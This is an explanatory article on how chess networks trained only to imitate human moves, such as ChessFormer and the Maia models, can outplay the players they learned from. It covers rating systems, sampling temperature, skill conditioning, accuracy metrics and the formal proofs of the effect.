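# How imitation-trained chess models outperform the players they learned from

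## Imitation, chess ratings and sampling temperature

An imitation model in chess is a neural network trained only to predict the move a player made next in a position from a human game. Its training includes no reward for winning, so a model that faithfully imitates weak players should play weakly. The people whose games form the training data are its demonstrators, though research papers often call them "experts" even when they play badly.

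Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, described ChessFormer, a network that outperformed the players it learned from. It trained only on games between players rated below 1000 on Lichess, a free chess site, but played at a rating of about 1500. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, gave the mean Lichess rating as 1525 and placed only 5% of players below 1000, so ChessFormer learned from roughly the weakest 5% of players and played close to the site's average. An earlier network, Maia 1, prompted the work. It was trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 and also performed at around 1500, as Zhang and Malach (2024) recount in a blog post also titled *Transcendence*. They and their co-authors call the effect transcendence, which means that an imitation model's average score is higher than that of its best single demonstrator.

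### Training by imitation

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats the problem as ordinary supervised prediction. The data are a long list of pairs, each a position and the move someone played there. For every position the network produces a policy, meaning a probability for each possible move, and training adjusts the network so that the moves people really played receive more probability. *Imitation Learning*, a survey of the field, gives the standard quantity to minimize (*Imitation Learning* (2021) writes it for any kind of action):

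L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(a | s)

The sum runs over all N recorded pairs, s is the position, a is the move played, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to that move. This average is the cross-entropy between the data and the policy. A recorded move adds nothing to it if the policy gave that move probability 1, and adds more as the probability falls towards zero.

Suppose 100 players reached the same position, and 50 of them played move A, 30 played B and 20 played C. A policy that gives these moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an average loss of 1.03 (using natural logarithms). Equal thirds give 1.10, and a bolder policy, with 0.9 on A and 0.05 on each of the others, gives 1.55. No policy can get below 1.03, because the loss, called cross-entropy, is the entropy of the players' choices, which is fixed, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero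 only when the policy equals the observed frequencies. The loss doesn't depend on how good the moves are, so if A is a blunder, the policy with the lowest loss still gives it a probability of one half.

In the ChessFormer data, however, most positions between about move 16 and the endgame occur only once, so the network has no frequencies to match and has to estimate them from similar positions. ChessFormer's input is the text of the game so far in standard notation, not a board, and it predicts the next character. The only other information in the training text is the result of each game. The Maia networks take the position itself and some of the game's recent history. Conventional chess engines search through possible future move sequences, but neither of these systems does. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg described the change of aim as a shift from asking "What move should be played?" to asking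 "What move will a human play?"

The theory of behaviour cloning gives a reason to expect the copy to play worse than the original. A small departure from the demonstrator early in a game can lead to positions that the demonstrator would never have reached, where the network has less data to guide it and departs further. In the classical bound, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024) set out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, the shortfall can be as large as the maximum total reward times the number of decisions times the rate of disagreement with the demonstrator. A player who makes 40 moves in a game worth at most one point could therefore lose about 0.4 of a point by disagreeing on 1% of moves. They also proved that, with the logarithmic loss above, the shortfall need not grow with the length of the game when the total reward is bounded, as it is in chess, provided among other things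 that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy. This makes a competent copy more plausible, but the results concern how far an imitator falls behind one demonstrator, whereas ChessFormer finished well ahead of many.

### What 500 rating points amount to

A chess rating is a forecast of results. Under the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised and the international federation FIDE adopted in 1970, the expected score of a player who is rated D points above an opponent is

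E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. For 500 points, 10^(−1.25) is 0.056, and E is about 0.95. A player rated 1500 should therefore take some 95 points from 100 games against a player rated 1000. (One passage in Zhang and colleagues' paper puts their under-1000 model nearer 1450, which would lower the figure to 0.93.)

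According to the course notes in University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), the 400 in the formula comes from the US federation's existing player classes, which were 200 points wide. Elo chose the scale so that a difference of one class would mean an expected score of roughly 75%. The official table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023) follows a slightly different curve, with expected scores of 0.76 for a 200-point difference and 0.96 for a 500-point difference.

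Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* compared the Elo formula's predictions with about 2.1 million tournament games and found them largely accurate. The biggest error came from ignoring the advantage of playing White, which is worth about 35 points. Favourites also scored a little less than predicted. Every player in the database was rated at least 2000, so the check does not cover the lower ratings of ChessFormer's demonstrators, but nothing in it suggests that a 500-point gap could be an artifact of the formula.

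Elo's system treats all ratings as equally precise, whether they rest on five games or five thousand, as Glickman (2000) pointed out in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*. This matters when rating a new program from a limited number of games. Glicko-2, the system behind Lichess ratings, gives each rating a deviation. The rating plus or minus two deviations gives a 95% interval, so a player at 1850 with a deviation of 50 probably has a true strength between 1750 and 1950. A third quantity, volatility, measures how erratic a player's results are. The curve for predicting results has the same shape as Elo's but flattens when the opponent's rating is uncertain. According to Lichess' *Frequently Asked Questions*, a newcomer starts at 1500 ± 1000, and the interval narrows as they play and widens again when they are inactive. *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*,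 an opinion piece on the site's blog, criticizes Lichess for updating ratings after each game, whereas Glickman's method processes games in batches.

These ratings aren't directly comparable across organizations. According to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*, FIDE uses Elo, Chess.com uses the original Glicko system and lets new players choose their starting rating, and Lichess uses Glicko-2 and starts everyone at 1500. The ratings would still differ if every site used the same formula, because a rating only measures a player against others in the same pool. Lichess keeps a separate rating for each speed of play. A claim that a model beat its demonstrators therefore needs both ratings on the same scale. A 1500 rating on Lichess doesn't show that a model is stronger than a player rated 1400 on Chess.com or by FIDE.

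### From prediction to move

A trained network gives each possible move a probability, and the program around it must then choose one. The simplest method is to sample, so if a move has probability 0.5, the program plays it half the time. Temperature, written τ, changes the probabilities before the program samples. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) defines it in the usual way, by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to one.

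The same three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At τ = 0.5 the power is 2, so the probabilities become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At τ = 0.1 the power is 10, and the first move's share rises above 0.99. A temperature of 1 leaves the policy unchanged, and temperatures above 1 flatten it (at τ = 2 the probabilities are about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26). As τ approaches zero, the program approaches greedy play, in which it always chooses the most probable move. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) describes that choice as a way to make a model's behaviour less noisy.

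Lowering the temperature makes the most probable move more probable but never changes the order of the moves. If the best move in the example is C, which only a fifth of the players chose, a temperature of 0.5 cuts its probability from 0.20 to 0.11, and a temperature of 0.1 reduces it to almost zero.

Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of temperature differs from the usual one. It applies an exponential function to the probabilities themselves, so at τ = 1 it would turn 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, whereas the usual definition would leave them unchanged. The two definitions agree in the limit of greedy play, which is the case that matters most for the paper's argument.

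The other concerns which probabilities a low temperature sharpens. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues stress that temperature acts on one token (the unit of text that the model predicts) at a time, without regard to what follows it. ChessFormer's tokens are single characters. If the pawn move e4 has probability 0.4 and the knight moves Nf3, Nc3 and Nh3 have 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, the letter N has a total of 0.6. A program that takes the most likely character at each step therefore starts with N and arrives at Nf3, although e4 was the most likely move. So near-zero temperature in a text-based chess model only approximates a vote for the most popular move. A network that assigns probabilities to whole moves doesn't have this problem.

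### Two controls that are easy to confuse

Some imitation models also accept a rating as an input, which is called skill conditioning. Raising this rating or lowering the temperature can make a model play better. The rating changes which players' moves the network predicts, while the temperature changes how the program picks a move from that prediction. The invented figures below show one position under each setting.

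| Rating input | Temperature | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1000 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 1900 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1900 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

If C is the best move, only raising the rating input can make it the model's most likely move, because stronger players choose it more often. Lowering the temperature at a rating input of 1000 makes the model play A more often. In a position where most of the weaker players find the right move and the rest make various mistakes, lowering the temperature is enough to let the model play better than the typical 1000-rated player while still predicting 1000-rated players.

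A model that plays at 1900 because its operator asked for 1900-rated moves has imitated 1900-rated players. ChessFormer received no ratings in training or in play, and its training data included no games by players rated above its cap, so nobody could make it play above that cap by asking for a better player's moves.

### Two readings of the gain

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the averaging of players' errors. Zhang and Malach illustrate this with Ben, who has never played chess and plays a game in front of an audience of 1000-rated players. Before each of his turns, everyone in the audience shouts a move, and Ben plays the loudest. Each of them would blunder once or twice in the game, but they seldom all blunder on the same turn, so Ben plays better than any of them. Similarly, a network that matches the move frequencies in its data learns how often players choose each move,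 and greedy play always picks the most frequent one. If 60% of players avoid a trap, a program that samples from the policy falls into it up to 40% of the time, while a greedy program never does.

Taking the most common answer, which is called denoising, removes idiosyncratic errors, the mistakes that few other demonstrators make in the same position. It does not remove shared errors. If 60% of players fall into the trap, a model that plays greedily falls into it every time. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that low temperature helps as long as the demonstrators' errors are uncorrelated. On this reading, the network adds no chess knowledge of its own. Zhang and colleagues say that denoising is not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not.

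The other reading is that training has produced an agent of the network's own, meaning a goal-pursuing process inside it that is not a copy or blend of the demonstrators' behaviour. The demonstrators were trying to win. To predict their moves in new positions, the network might work out which side stands better and which moves help the side to play, then add the kinds of mistake that people at that level make. Low temperature would remove much of the added error, leaving the network's own attempt to win, at whatever strength it had reached. The 1500 rating would then measure the strength of that process, and the demonstrators' ratings would be weak evidence of its upper limit.

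Both accounts describe the same training procedure and the same rating, but they differ on where the top move comes from in a new position. The averaging account explains it as an estimate of what most of the demonstrators would have played there, while the agent account explains it as the move that the network's own process selects in order to win.

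## How a chess model is told what strength to play at

ChessFormer is unusual in having no rating input. Most chess models trained on human games take the players' ratings along with the position, because their makers wanted practice opponents and teaching tools for people of every strength. These models differ mainly in how the rating enters the network. The choice affects which players' games a prediction draws on, and what happens when a user asks for a strength that no player in the training data had.

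### Separate networks and rating categories

The first Maia has no rating input, so the user sets its strength by choosing one of nine networks. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues trained one network for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, using 12 million Lichess games per network in which both players belonged to the band. They took the design from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns by playing against itself, but trained it on human games and removed the search, which had made its predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Showing the network the previous 12 half-moves raised accuracy by another 3 points.

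Each network was most accurate on players rated near its training band, usually slightly above it. The 1100 network best predicted players in the 1200s, the 1500 network those in the 1700s, and the 1900 network those in its own band. The upward shift fits the averaging account, because the most common move among 1100-rated players may be one that a somewhat better player tends to choose. But stronger players are also easier to predict in general, which would shift the results the same way, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

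Training the networks separately made their predictions inconsistent from one rating to the next. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) took a sample of positions and checked whether the probability of the correct move rose with every step up in rating. With the nine original networks, it did so in about 1% of positions. Often one network found the right move, the next missed it and the one after found it again, which is not how people improve. With Maia-2, a single network for all ratings, the probability rose at every step in 27% of positions.

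Maia-2 sorts the player to move and the opponent into rating categories. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same network, gives 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, though the boundaries printed in the original Maia-2 paper would make 12. Each category has a learned vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network.

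These vectors act on the network's attention layers. Earlier layers, which never receive the rating, turn the board into a set of feature maps, each responding to some pattern of pieces. In an attention layer, every map produces a query and a key, both lists of numbers, and the better one map's query fits another's key, the more it draws on that other map. Maia-2 adds the ratings to the queries:

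Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o)W*

Here Q is the ordinary query, e_a and e_o are the vectors for the active player and the opponent, ⊕ joins them end to end, and W* is a learned matrix that converts the result to the right size. A different rating therefore changes how the network weighs the same board features. Jiao and colleagues' probes suggest that the features remain largely intact when the rating is set low.

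The player's own rating affects the model's predictions much more than the opponent's does. Tang and colleagues found that changing the player's rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, compared with up to 6% for the opponent's rating. When they removed the rating-sensitive attention from a version trained on less data, accuracy fell only from 52.7% to 51.8%. Evidently, a model can predict most human moves without much information about the player's strength.

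Maia-2's rating categories are coarse, so players rated 1510 and 1590 share one vector, and everyone above 2000 shares another. Tang and colleagues chose categories because playing style doesn't change in proportion to rating, and a separate vector for each category lets the network learn whatever differences the data contain.

### A line between two vectors

Allie replaces the categories with a continuous scale of playing strength. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) treated a chess game as a text whose words are moves. Their model, Allie, is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It receives the two players' ratings and the time control, followed by the moves so far, and predicts the next move. It also predicts how long a person would think and whether they would resign.

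A separate token for every rating would have left few games for each, and the network would have had no reason to treat 1500 and 1505 as close together. Allie therefore learns only two rating vectors, a weak one for 500 and a strong one for 3000, and mixes them for a player rated k:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, with γ = (3000 − k)/2500

Maia-3 uses the same mixture with more distant endpoints, 0 and 5000. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced it together with a new network architecture. (That architecture's name differs from ChessFormer's by one capital letter, but the two systems are unrelated.) Its weight is

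γ = (5000 − k)/5000

For k = 1000, γ is 4000/5000, or 0.8, so the rating vector is 0.8 of the weak vector plus 0.2 of the strong one. For k = 2500, γ is 0.5, so the two have equal weight. Allie's formula gives the weak vector a weight of 0.8 at 1000 and 0.2 at 2500. The weights mean little by themselves, and a weight of 0.5 doesn't mean half the playing strength, because training adjusts the weak and strong vectors to whatever values make the mixtures predict best.

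Maia-3 treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Each square's input consists of 96 numbers that record which piece stood there in the current position and the seven before it, and 256 numbers for the two players' rating vectors. Both ratings are therefore present at every square from the first layer onwards. Monroe and colleagues note that a single number per rating could have represented just as much, but they used vectors so that the design could later be extended to the styles of individual players.

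Where the rating enters the network may not matter much. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) added the players' remaining clock time to the Maia-3 architecture, once as extra tokens and once attached to every square, as the ratings are. The two versions differed in accuracy by about 0.15 percentage points.

The mix of training games also affects what a network can learn from a rating input. Most Lichess games are between players of middling strength, so a network trained on the raw mixture would have few examples of very weak or very strong play. Monroe and colleagues divided the games into 22 rating bins, 20 of them covering 600 to 2600 in steps of 100, and sampled about equally from each. Allie's training data were balanced similarly.

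### Instructions in words

A language model can receive the rating as text, but may ignore it. *ChessGPT* (2023) tested a language model trained on chess with different ratings in the prompt, and the quality of its moves barely changed. The paper suggests that the model may have learned one average policy for all ratings.

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) had more success by using a chess network to predict moves and a language model only to encode the instruction, such as a rating, a title or an opening. The chess network is a copy of a Leela network whose parameters stay fixed. A second branch uses the encoded instruction to add corrections to the Leela network's layers. These corrections start at zero, so before training UniMaia predicts the same moves as Leela. Training on human games then teaches it when to predict different ones.

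Siu and Istead generated the instructions by filling about 2,200 templates with details of real games. As the stated rating rises, the probabilities of the main candidate moves shift gradually, with some local fluctuations. Small changes in wording can noticeably change the model's moves, a problem that a numerical input doesn't have.

UniMaia is weak evidence on whether a model trained only by imitation can surpass the players it learned from. Its fixed part learned chess from games that Leela, a strong engine, played against itself, so a move better than any in the human data could come from Leela. Maia, Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3 learned chess from human games instead.

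### What move-matching accuracy rewards

Researchers usually compare these models by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. Monroe and colleagues used a common test set that the Allie team had built from 2022 Lichess blitz games. It has 884,049 positions and leaves out each side's first five moves, which players often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

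| Model | How the rating enters | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | Mixture of two vectors, 0 and 5000 | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Allie with search | Mixture of two vectors, 500 and 3000 | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | The same | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-2 | One vector per category | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Maia | The network nearest the player's rating | 92 million in all | 51.6% |

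The table doesn't show which way of giving a model the rating works best, because the models differ in other ways too. Maia-2 sees only the current board and learned from slower games than those in the test, while Allie and Maia-3 see earlier moves and learned from blitz. Monroe and colleagues found that a small version of Maia-3 lost 1.4 points without the earlier positions. GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, scored 53.7% on the same test, ahead of Maia-2.

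Maia-3 no longer holds the record. Dziwniel and Lu tested Maia-3 and their own clock-aware model on games from May 2026. Under Maia-3's test rules, Maia-3 scored 57.5% and the clock-aware model scored 57.9%. With faster games and time scrambles included, they scored 55.5% and 56.8%.

None of these models is likely to predict close to 100% of human moves, because people with the same rating choose different moves in the same position. Monroe and colleagues believe that accuracy levels off at around 50% for weak and middling players. They see more room for improvement with strong players, whose moves are more consistent but harder to work out. Larger networks improved accuracy several times more for strong players than for the others.

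The metric depends only on the policy's top move. Suppose again that 50% of the players choose move A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A policy with exactly these probabilities scores 50% because its top move is A. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.9 also scores 50%, although it badly misrepresents the players. Sampling from the first policy reproduces the players' distribution of moves but matches a randomly chosen player only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), whereas always playing A matches 50% of the time.

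Siu and Istead tested Allie without search on their own version of the common test. Its top move matched the human move in 56.4% of positions, while a move sampled from its probabilities would have matched in 44.1%, a figure they call expected accuracy.

Model rankings can depend on the measure. On a test of slower games, Allie scored higher on top moves than a version of UniMaia trained on additional timing data (56.0% to 54.9%), but lower on expected accuracy (43.5% to 44.3%). On a chess-programming forum, the developer of *Nova*, another engine meant to play like a person, reported a similar reversal between Nova and Maia-3. Maia-3 scored higher on top moves (54.8% to 54.6%), while Nova gave a higher average probability to the move played (42.5% to 42.1%).

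Expected accuracy is also biased, because shifting more probability to the most common move always raises it. In the example, the policy that gives A a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each has an expected accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 38% for the faithful policy. The logarithmic loss used in training doesn't have this flaw, because only the true frequencies minimize it.

Perplexity, the exponential of that loss, is the better measure of imitation for the same reason. It can be read as the number of equally likely moves that would leave the model just as uncertain. The faithful policy has a perplexity of 2.8 and the overconfident one 4.7. Tang and colleagues reported an average of 4.07 for Maia-2 and 4.67 for the best of the original Maia networks, a clearer improvement than Maia-2's gain of about two percentage points in accuracy.

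A program meant to play like one person at a given level has to sample its moves. Someone who chooses the group's favourite move 55% of the time would do so ten times in a row about once in 400 attempts, if the choices were independent, while greedy play always chooses it. Sampling is also imperfect, because it resembles drawing a new member of the group for every move, and a real player has habits. Carlson (2026) reports in *Matilda* that earlier researchers gained 4 to 5 points of accuracy by fine-tuning Maia on individual players' games, but needed at least 5,000 games from each player.

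### A rating selects a group of demonstrators

A network without a rating input learns a blend of all its demonstrators. If p_k(a | s) is the probability that players rated k choose move a in position s, and w_k(s) is the share of such players among those who reach the position, the blend is

p(a | s) = Σ w_k(s) p_k(a | s)

Skill conditioning replaces the sum with one of its terms, such as p_1900 for a request of 1900.

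In the earlier table's invented figures, players rated 1000 choose moves A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while players rated 1900 choose them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose the moves lead to average scores of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.60.

| Way of choosing the move | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sampling at rating 1000 | 0.435 |
| Greedy play at rating 1000 | 0.45 |
| Sampling at rating 1900 | 0.51 |
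| Greedy play at rating 1900 | 0.60 |

Each sampled score equals the average score of the group the model imitates. Over whole games, too, a perfect copy of a group's move probabilities, sampled at temperature 1, would play the same mixture of good and bad games as the group and have the same average score against the same opponents. Some members of the group are better than its average, so the copy would be weaker than the best of them. Here, raising the rating from 1000 to 1900 improves play because the model imitates better players, and only greedy play makes the model better than the group it imitates.

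Dziwniel and Lu tested something close to this, using clock time as the condition. They sampled moves at temperature 1 and used the engine Stockfish to measure their quality in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Human players lost an average of 60 centipawns per move when they had plenty of time and 136 when they had less than 5% of it left. The network that received the clock time as input stayed within a few centipawns of the human average throughout.

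An otherwise similar network without the clock as an input played too weakly when time was ample, but in severe time trouble its moves were about 15 centipawns better than those of the people it was imitating. Dziwniel and Lu attribute this to a single policy averaged over situations that the network couldn't tell apart. Even without a low temperature, it outplayed people in time trouble, partly because the average included moves by people who had time to think. A missing rating input could have the same effect. A model trained on mixed ratings should play better than its weakest demonstrators because it also learned from stronger players. Outplaying the weakest demonstrators is not transcendence, since the strongest may still be better than the model.

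Even when a model isn't given a rating, the earlier moves in a game carry some information about the players' strength. Early blunders reveal something about the person who made them, and Monroe and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier positions help Maia-3 most with weak players. ChessFormer takes the whole game so far as input, so after a well-played opening it could in principle favour the moves of the stronger players it learned from, though those players would still be below its rating cap.

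### Requests above the data

The designs respond differently to a rating that no demonstrator had. The original Maia has no network above 1900. Maia-2 treats 2800 the same as 2050, so the user gets the average of everyone above 2000. Allie and Maia-3 apply their usual formulas to such ratings. For a rating of 4000, Maia-3 uses a mixture of 0.2 weak and 0.8 strong. For 3500, Allie uses 1.2 times its strong vector minus 0.2 times its weak one.

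Siu and Istead report that Lichess ratings in early 2026 ranged from roughly 400 to 3400, which corresponds to γ values from about 0.92 to 0.32 in Maia-3. The training loss measures the network's predictions only within this range, so it doesn't directly constrain what the network does at ratings outside it, such as 4000.

The network might have learned a general relation, for example that players miss fewer tactical threats as their rating rises, and this relation could continue somewhat beyond the highest rating in the training data. Its moves would then be better than those of any player it learned from, for a different reason than the averaging of errors. The effect of the rating might instead level off, or an unfamiliar vector might make the play worse.

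Monroe and colleagues don't report testing Maia-3 at ratings above those in its data, and the data is already sparse well below the top of that range. All games with an average rating above 2600 share one of the 22 training bins. The common test set has only 205 positions rated above 2850, so they added more recent games to measure accuracy at the extremes, up to about 2950.

Carlson's *Matilda* comes closest to testing rating conditioning at the top of the range. It takes the 16 moves that a mid-sized Maia-3 considers most likely, adds Stockfish's evaluation of each, and trains a small second network to adjust the probabilities. The size of the improvement indicates how much Maia-3 was missing. The adjustment reduced the logarithmic loss by about 0.5% for players rated 2500 to 2800, 4.3% at 2800 to 2900, 11.9% at 2900 to 3000 and 21.9% above 3000. Carlson concludes that Maia-3's rating conditioning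 "loses its grounding" at the top, where calculation matters more.

Below 2800, only the slower games had engine evaluations, so the jump at that point partly reflects the addition of evaluations for faster games. This can't explain the continued rise above 2800, where all positions had them. Maia-3's top-move accuracy hardly fell, from 62.4% at 2500–2600 to 61.1% above 3000, which again shows that this metric can miss large differences. Carlson measured how well Maia-3 predicts elite players, which is different from whether it plays like one when asked for 3000.

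Carlson also found that, before filtering, accounts labelled as bots or flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied 59–77% of the data at ratings of 2900 to 3000 and 76–98% above 3000. Monroe and colleagues describe no filter for such accounts in their own training data. If those games were included, the network would partly imitate chess engines at very high rating settings, and strong play there would not show that it had gone beyond human examples.

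The only reported test outside the range of the training data used ratings below it. Lichess did not allow ratings below 600 during the years that supplied UniMaia's training games. When Siu and Istead requested ratings far below that, the model drifted back towards stronger play. They attribute this to the fixed Leela network, which has more influence where human data are lacking. Maia-3 contains no such network and might behave differently, but the result shows that a trend within the training range need not continue outside it.

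A direct test would be to train a network that has Maia-3's rating input only on games by players rated below, say, 1500, and then set that input to 2000. The result would have to be compared with greedy play at 1500, because averaging alone might make the model stronger than the players it learned from.

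## What the proofs say about beating the demonstrators

*Playing as well as the demonstrator* was long taken to be the most that imitation could achieve.

*Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021), a paper on a network that learned a shooting game by imitation, lists this ceiling as a drawback of the method. Zhang and colleagues proved that the ceiling applies to a perfect copy that samples its moves, and that greedy play can exceed it. Their proofs concern a simplified model of imitation, so how much they explain about chess depends on how closely chess fits that model.

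### The model and the limit on sampling

The model has k demonstrators. Demonstrator i follows a policy f_i, which gives move a the probability f_i(a | s) in position s. All the demonstrators face the same distribution of positions, and every possible position has some chance of appearing. Whenever one does, a demonstrator drawn at random makes the move. The training data therefore follow the average policy:

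f̄(a | s) = (1/k) Σ f_i(a | s)

A reward r(s, a) gives the value of each move in each position. A policy's reward in one position is the average value of the moves it might choose:

r_s(f) = Σ f(a | s) r(s, a)

A policy's overall reward, R(f), is the average of r_s(f) over a set of test positions. The learner has unlimited data and can represent any policy, so minimizing the cross-entropy gives it exactly f̄. Transcendence means the learner's overall reward is higher than the largest R(f_i).

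Proposition 1 states that this never happens if the learner samples from f̄. The reward is linear in the policy: each move's probability is multiplied by a fixed number, and the results are added up. Averaging the policies therefore averages their rewards:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i)

If three demonstrators have rewards of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the learner gets 0.4. It can equal the best demonstrator only if all of them are equally good. Some players contribute more games than others, but that alone doesn't let the learner beat the best one, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest value. However, the proof requires each demonstrator's weight to be the same in every position.

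### Greedy play as a vote

The limit does not apply to greedy play because choosing the most probable move is not a linear operation. Each demonstrator in effect casts one vote, possibly split between several moves, and greedy play chooses the move with the most votes. Suppose there are three moves and the middle one is best. One player chooses the left, middle and right moves with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another with probabilities of 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Because the players make different mistakes, their average policy is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Greedy play on this average always chooses the best move, although a greedy copy of either player alone would never choose it.

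By Proposition 2, greedy play beats the best demonstrator if and only if the learner does so at some temperature below 1 and at every lower temperature, including zero. As the temperature falls to zero, the learner's policy approaches greedy play, and its reward approaches the greedy reward. If the greedy reward is strictly higher than the best demonstrator's, the learner's reward must therefore also be higher at low enough temperatures. The converse holds because temperature zero is greedy play. The proposition doesn't show that greedy play beats any demonstrator, or how low the temperature has to be.

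Propositions 3 and 4 give two cases in which greedy play does beat the demonstrators. In Proposition 3, a single demonstrator picks uniformly at random from the M possible moves with probability ρ and otherwise plays the best move. With 30 moves and ρ = 0.9, the best move has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/30, or 0.13, and every other move has 0.03, so greedy play always plays the best move. The result holds for any ρ below 1, so a model can outperform its only demonstrator.

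In Proposition 4, each demonstrator plays perfectly in one group of positions and at random in the others. With three such specialists, three equally common groups and 30 legal moves per position, the average policy gives the best move a probability of 1/3 + (2/3)/30, or about 0.36, and each other move about 0.02. Each specialist finds the best move in about 36% of positions overall, and so does a learner that samples its moves from the average policy. A learner that plays greedily, always choosing the most probable move, finds the best move in every position. The test has to include positions from at least two groups, since otherwise one specialist would be perfect on it.

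Both propositions imply that greedy play is perfect, but ChessFormer plays at only about 1500. The propositions assume that mistakes are spread evenly over all the moves, so that no wrong move can get enough votes to win, but real players' mistakes are less evenly spread.

### When most players fall for the same trap

Suppose there are two kinds of position, and a move scores 1 if it is the best and 0 otherwise. In ordinary positions, 40% of players find the best move and 5% choose each of twelve bad moves. In trap positions, 45% find the best move and 55% make the same blunder, perhaps by taking a piece that looks free. Players do slightly better in trap positions, but greedy play, which always picks the most common move, scores 1 in ordinary positions and 0 in trap positions.

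If t is the share of traps, greedy play averages 1 − t and sampling averages 0.40(1 − t) + 0.45t. Greedy play is better as long as

1 − t > 0.40 + 0.05t

which means that t must be below 0.60/1.05, or about 57%. This compares greedy play with the average player. To achieve transcendence it must beat the best one, and a player who finds the best move in 70% of all positions would lose to greedy play only if traps made up less than 30%.

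The table adds a temperature of 0.5, using the usual formula.

| Way of choosing the move | Ordinary positions | Traps | Overall, 10% traps | Overall, 50% traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (τ = 1) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Greedy play | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A temperature of 0.5 outperforms greedy play when more than about 28% of positions are traps, because it removes most of the scattered mistakes and makes the popular blunder only slightly more likely.

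These intermediate figures depend on the temperature formula. The formula in Zhang and colleagues' proofs exponentiates the probabilities themselves. With it, τ = 1 would reduce the best move's probability in an ordinary position from 0.40 to 0.11, and τ would have to fall to about 0.17 to bring it back to 0.40. This doesn't affect the proofs, which use only the limit as τ approaches zero. But τ in the propositions differs from τ in the paper's experiments, where a temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged.

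### Condorcet's jury theorem

The idea that a majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. His theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. If the voters are right independently of one another, each with the same probability above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

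A chess position usually offers far more than two moves, and the best may attract less than half the votes. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends Condorcet's jury theorem to this case, requiring only that each voter be more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option. Suppose there are five options, and each voter chooses the correct one with probability 0.35 and the others with probabilities 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The correct option then gets the most votes, without a tie, about 51% of the time with 11 voters, 88% with 51 and 97% with 101.

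Zhang and colleagues' model amounts to a vote among unlimited players, so the most probable move always wins. That is the best move in ordinary positions, but in the traps, adding voters makes the blunder more likely to win. A single player avoids the blunder 45% of the time, a majority of 101 players about 16%, and a majority of 1,001 less than 0.1%.

The independence condition is harder to satisfy than it looks. According to the encyclopedia entry, people who never communicate can still make the same errors because they share evidence and ways of thinking. Two chess players who have never met can see the same undefended piece and have learned the same rules of thumb. Their errors are therefore correlated across positions. If one player goes wrong, the position is more likely to be a trap, so the other is more likely to go wrong too.

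Looking at one position at a time removes this correlation, since players in separate games don't influence each other's choices there. But in a trap each player is more likely to be wrong than right, so the theorem's other condition fails. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It replaces the competence condition with a weaker one, under which voters may do badly on some problems if they do correspondingly well on others at least as often. The majority still becomes more reliable as voters are added, but its reliability levels off below certainty. With two options and no ties, the limit is the share of problems on which the typical voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

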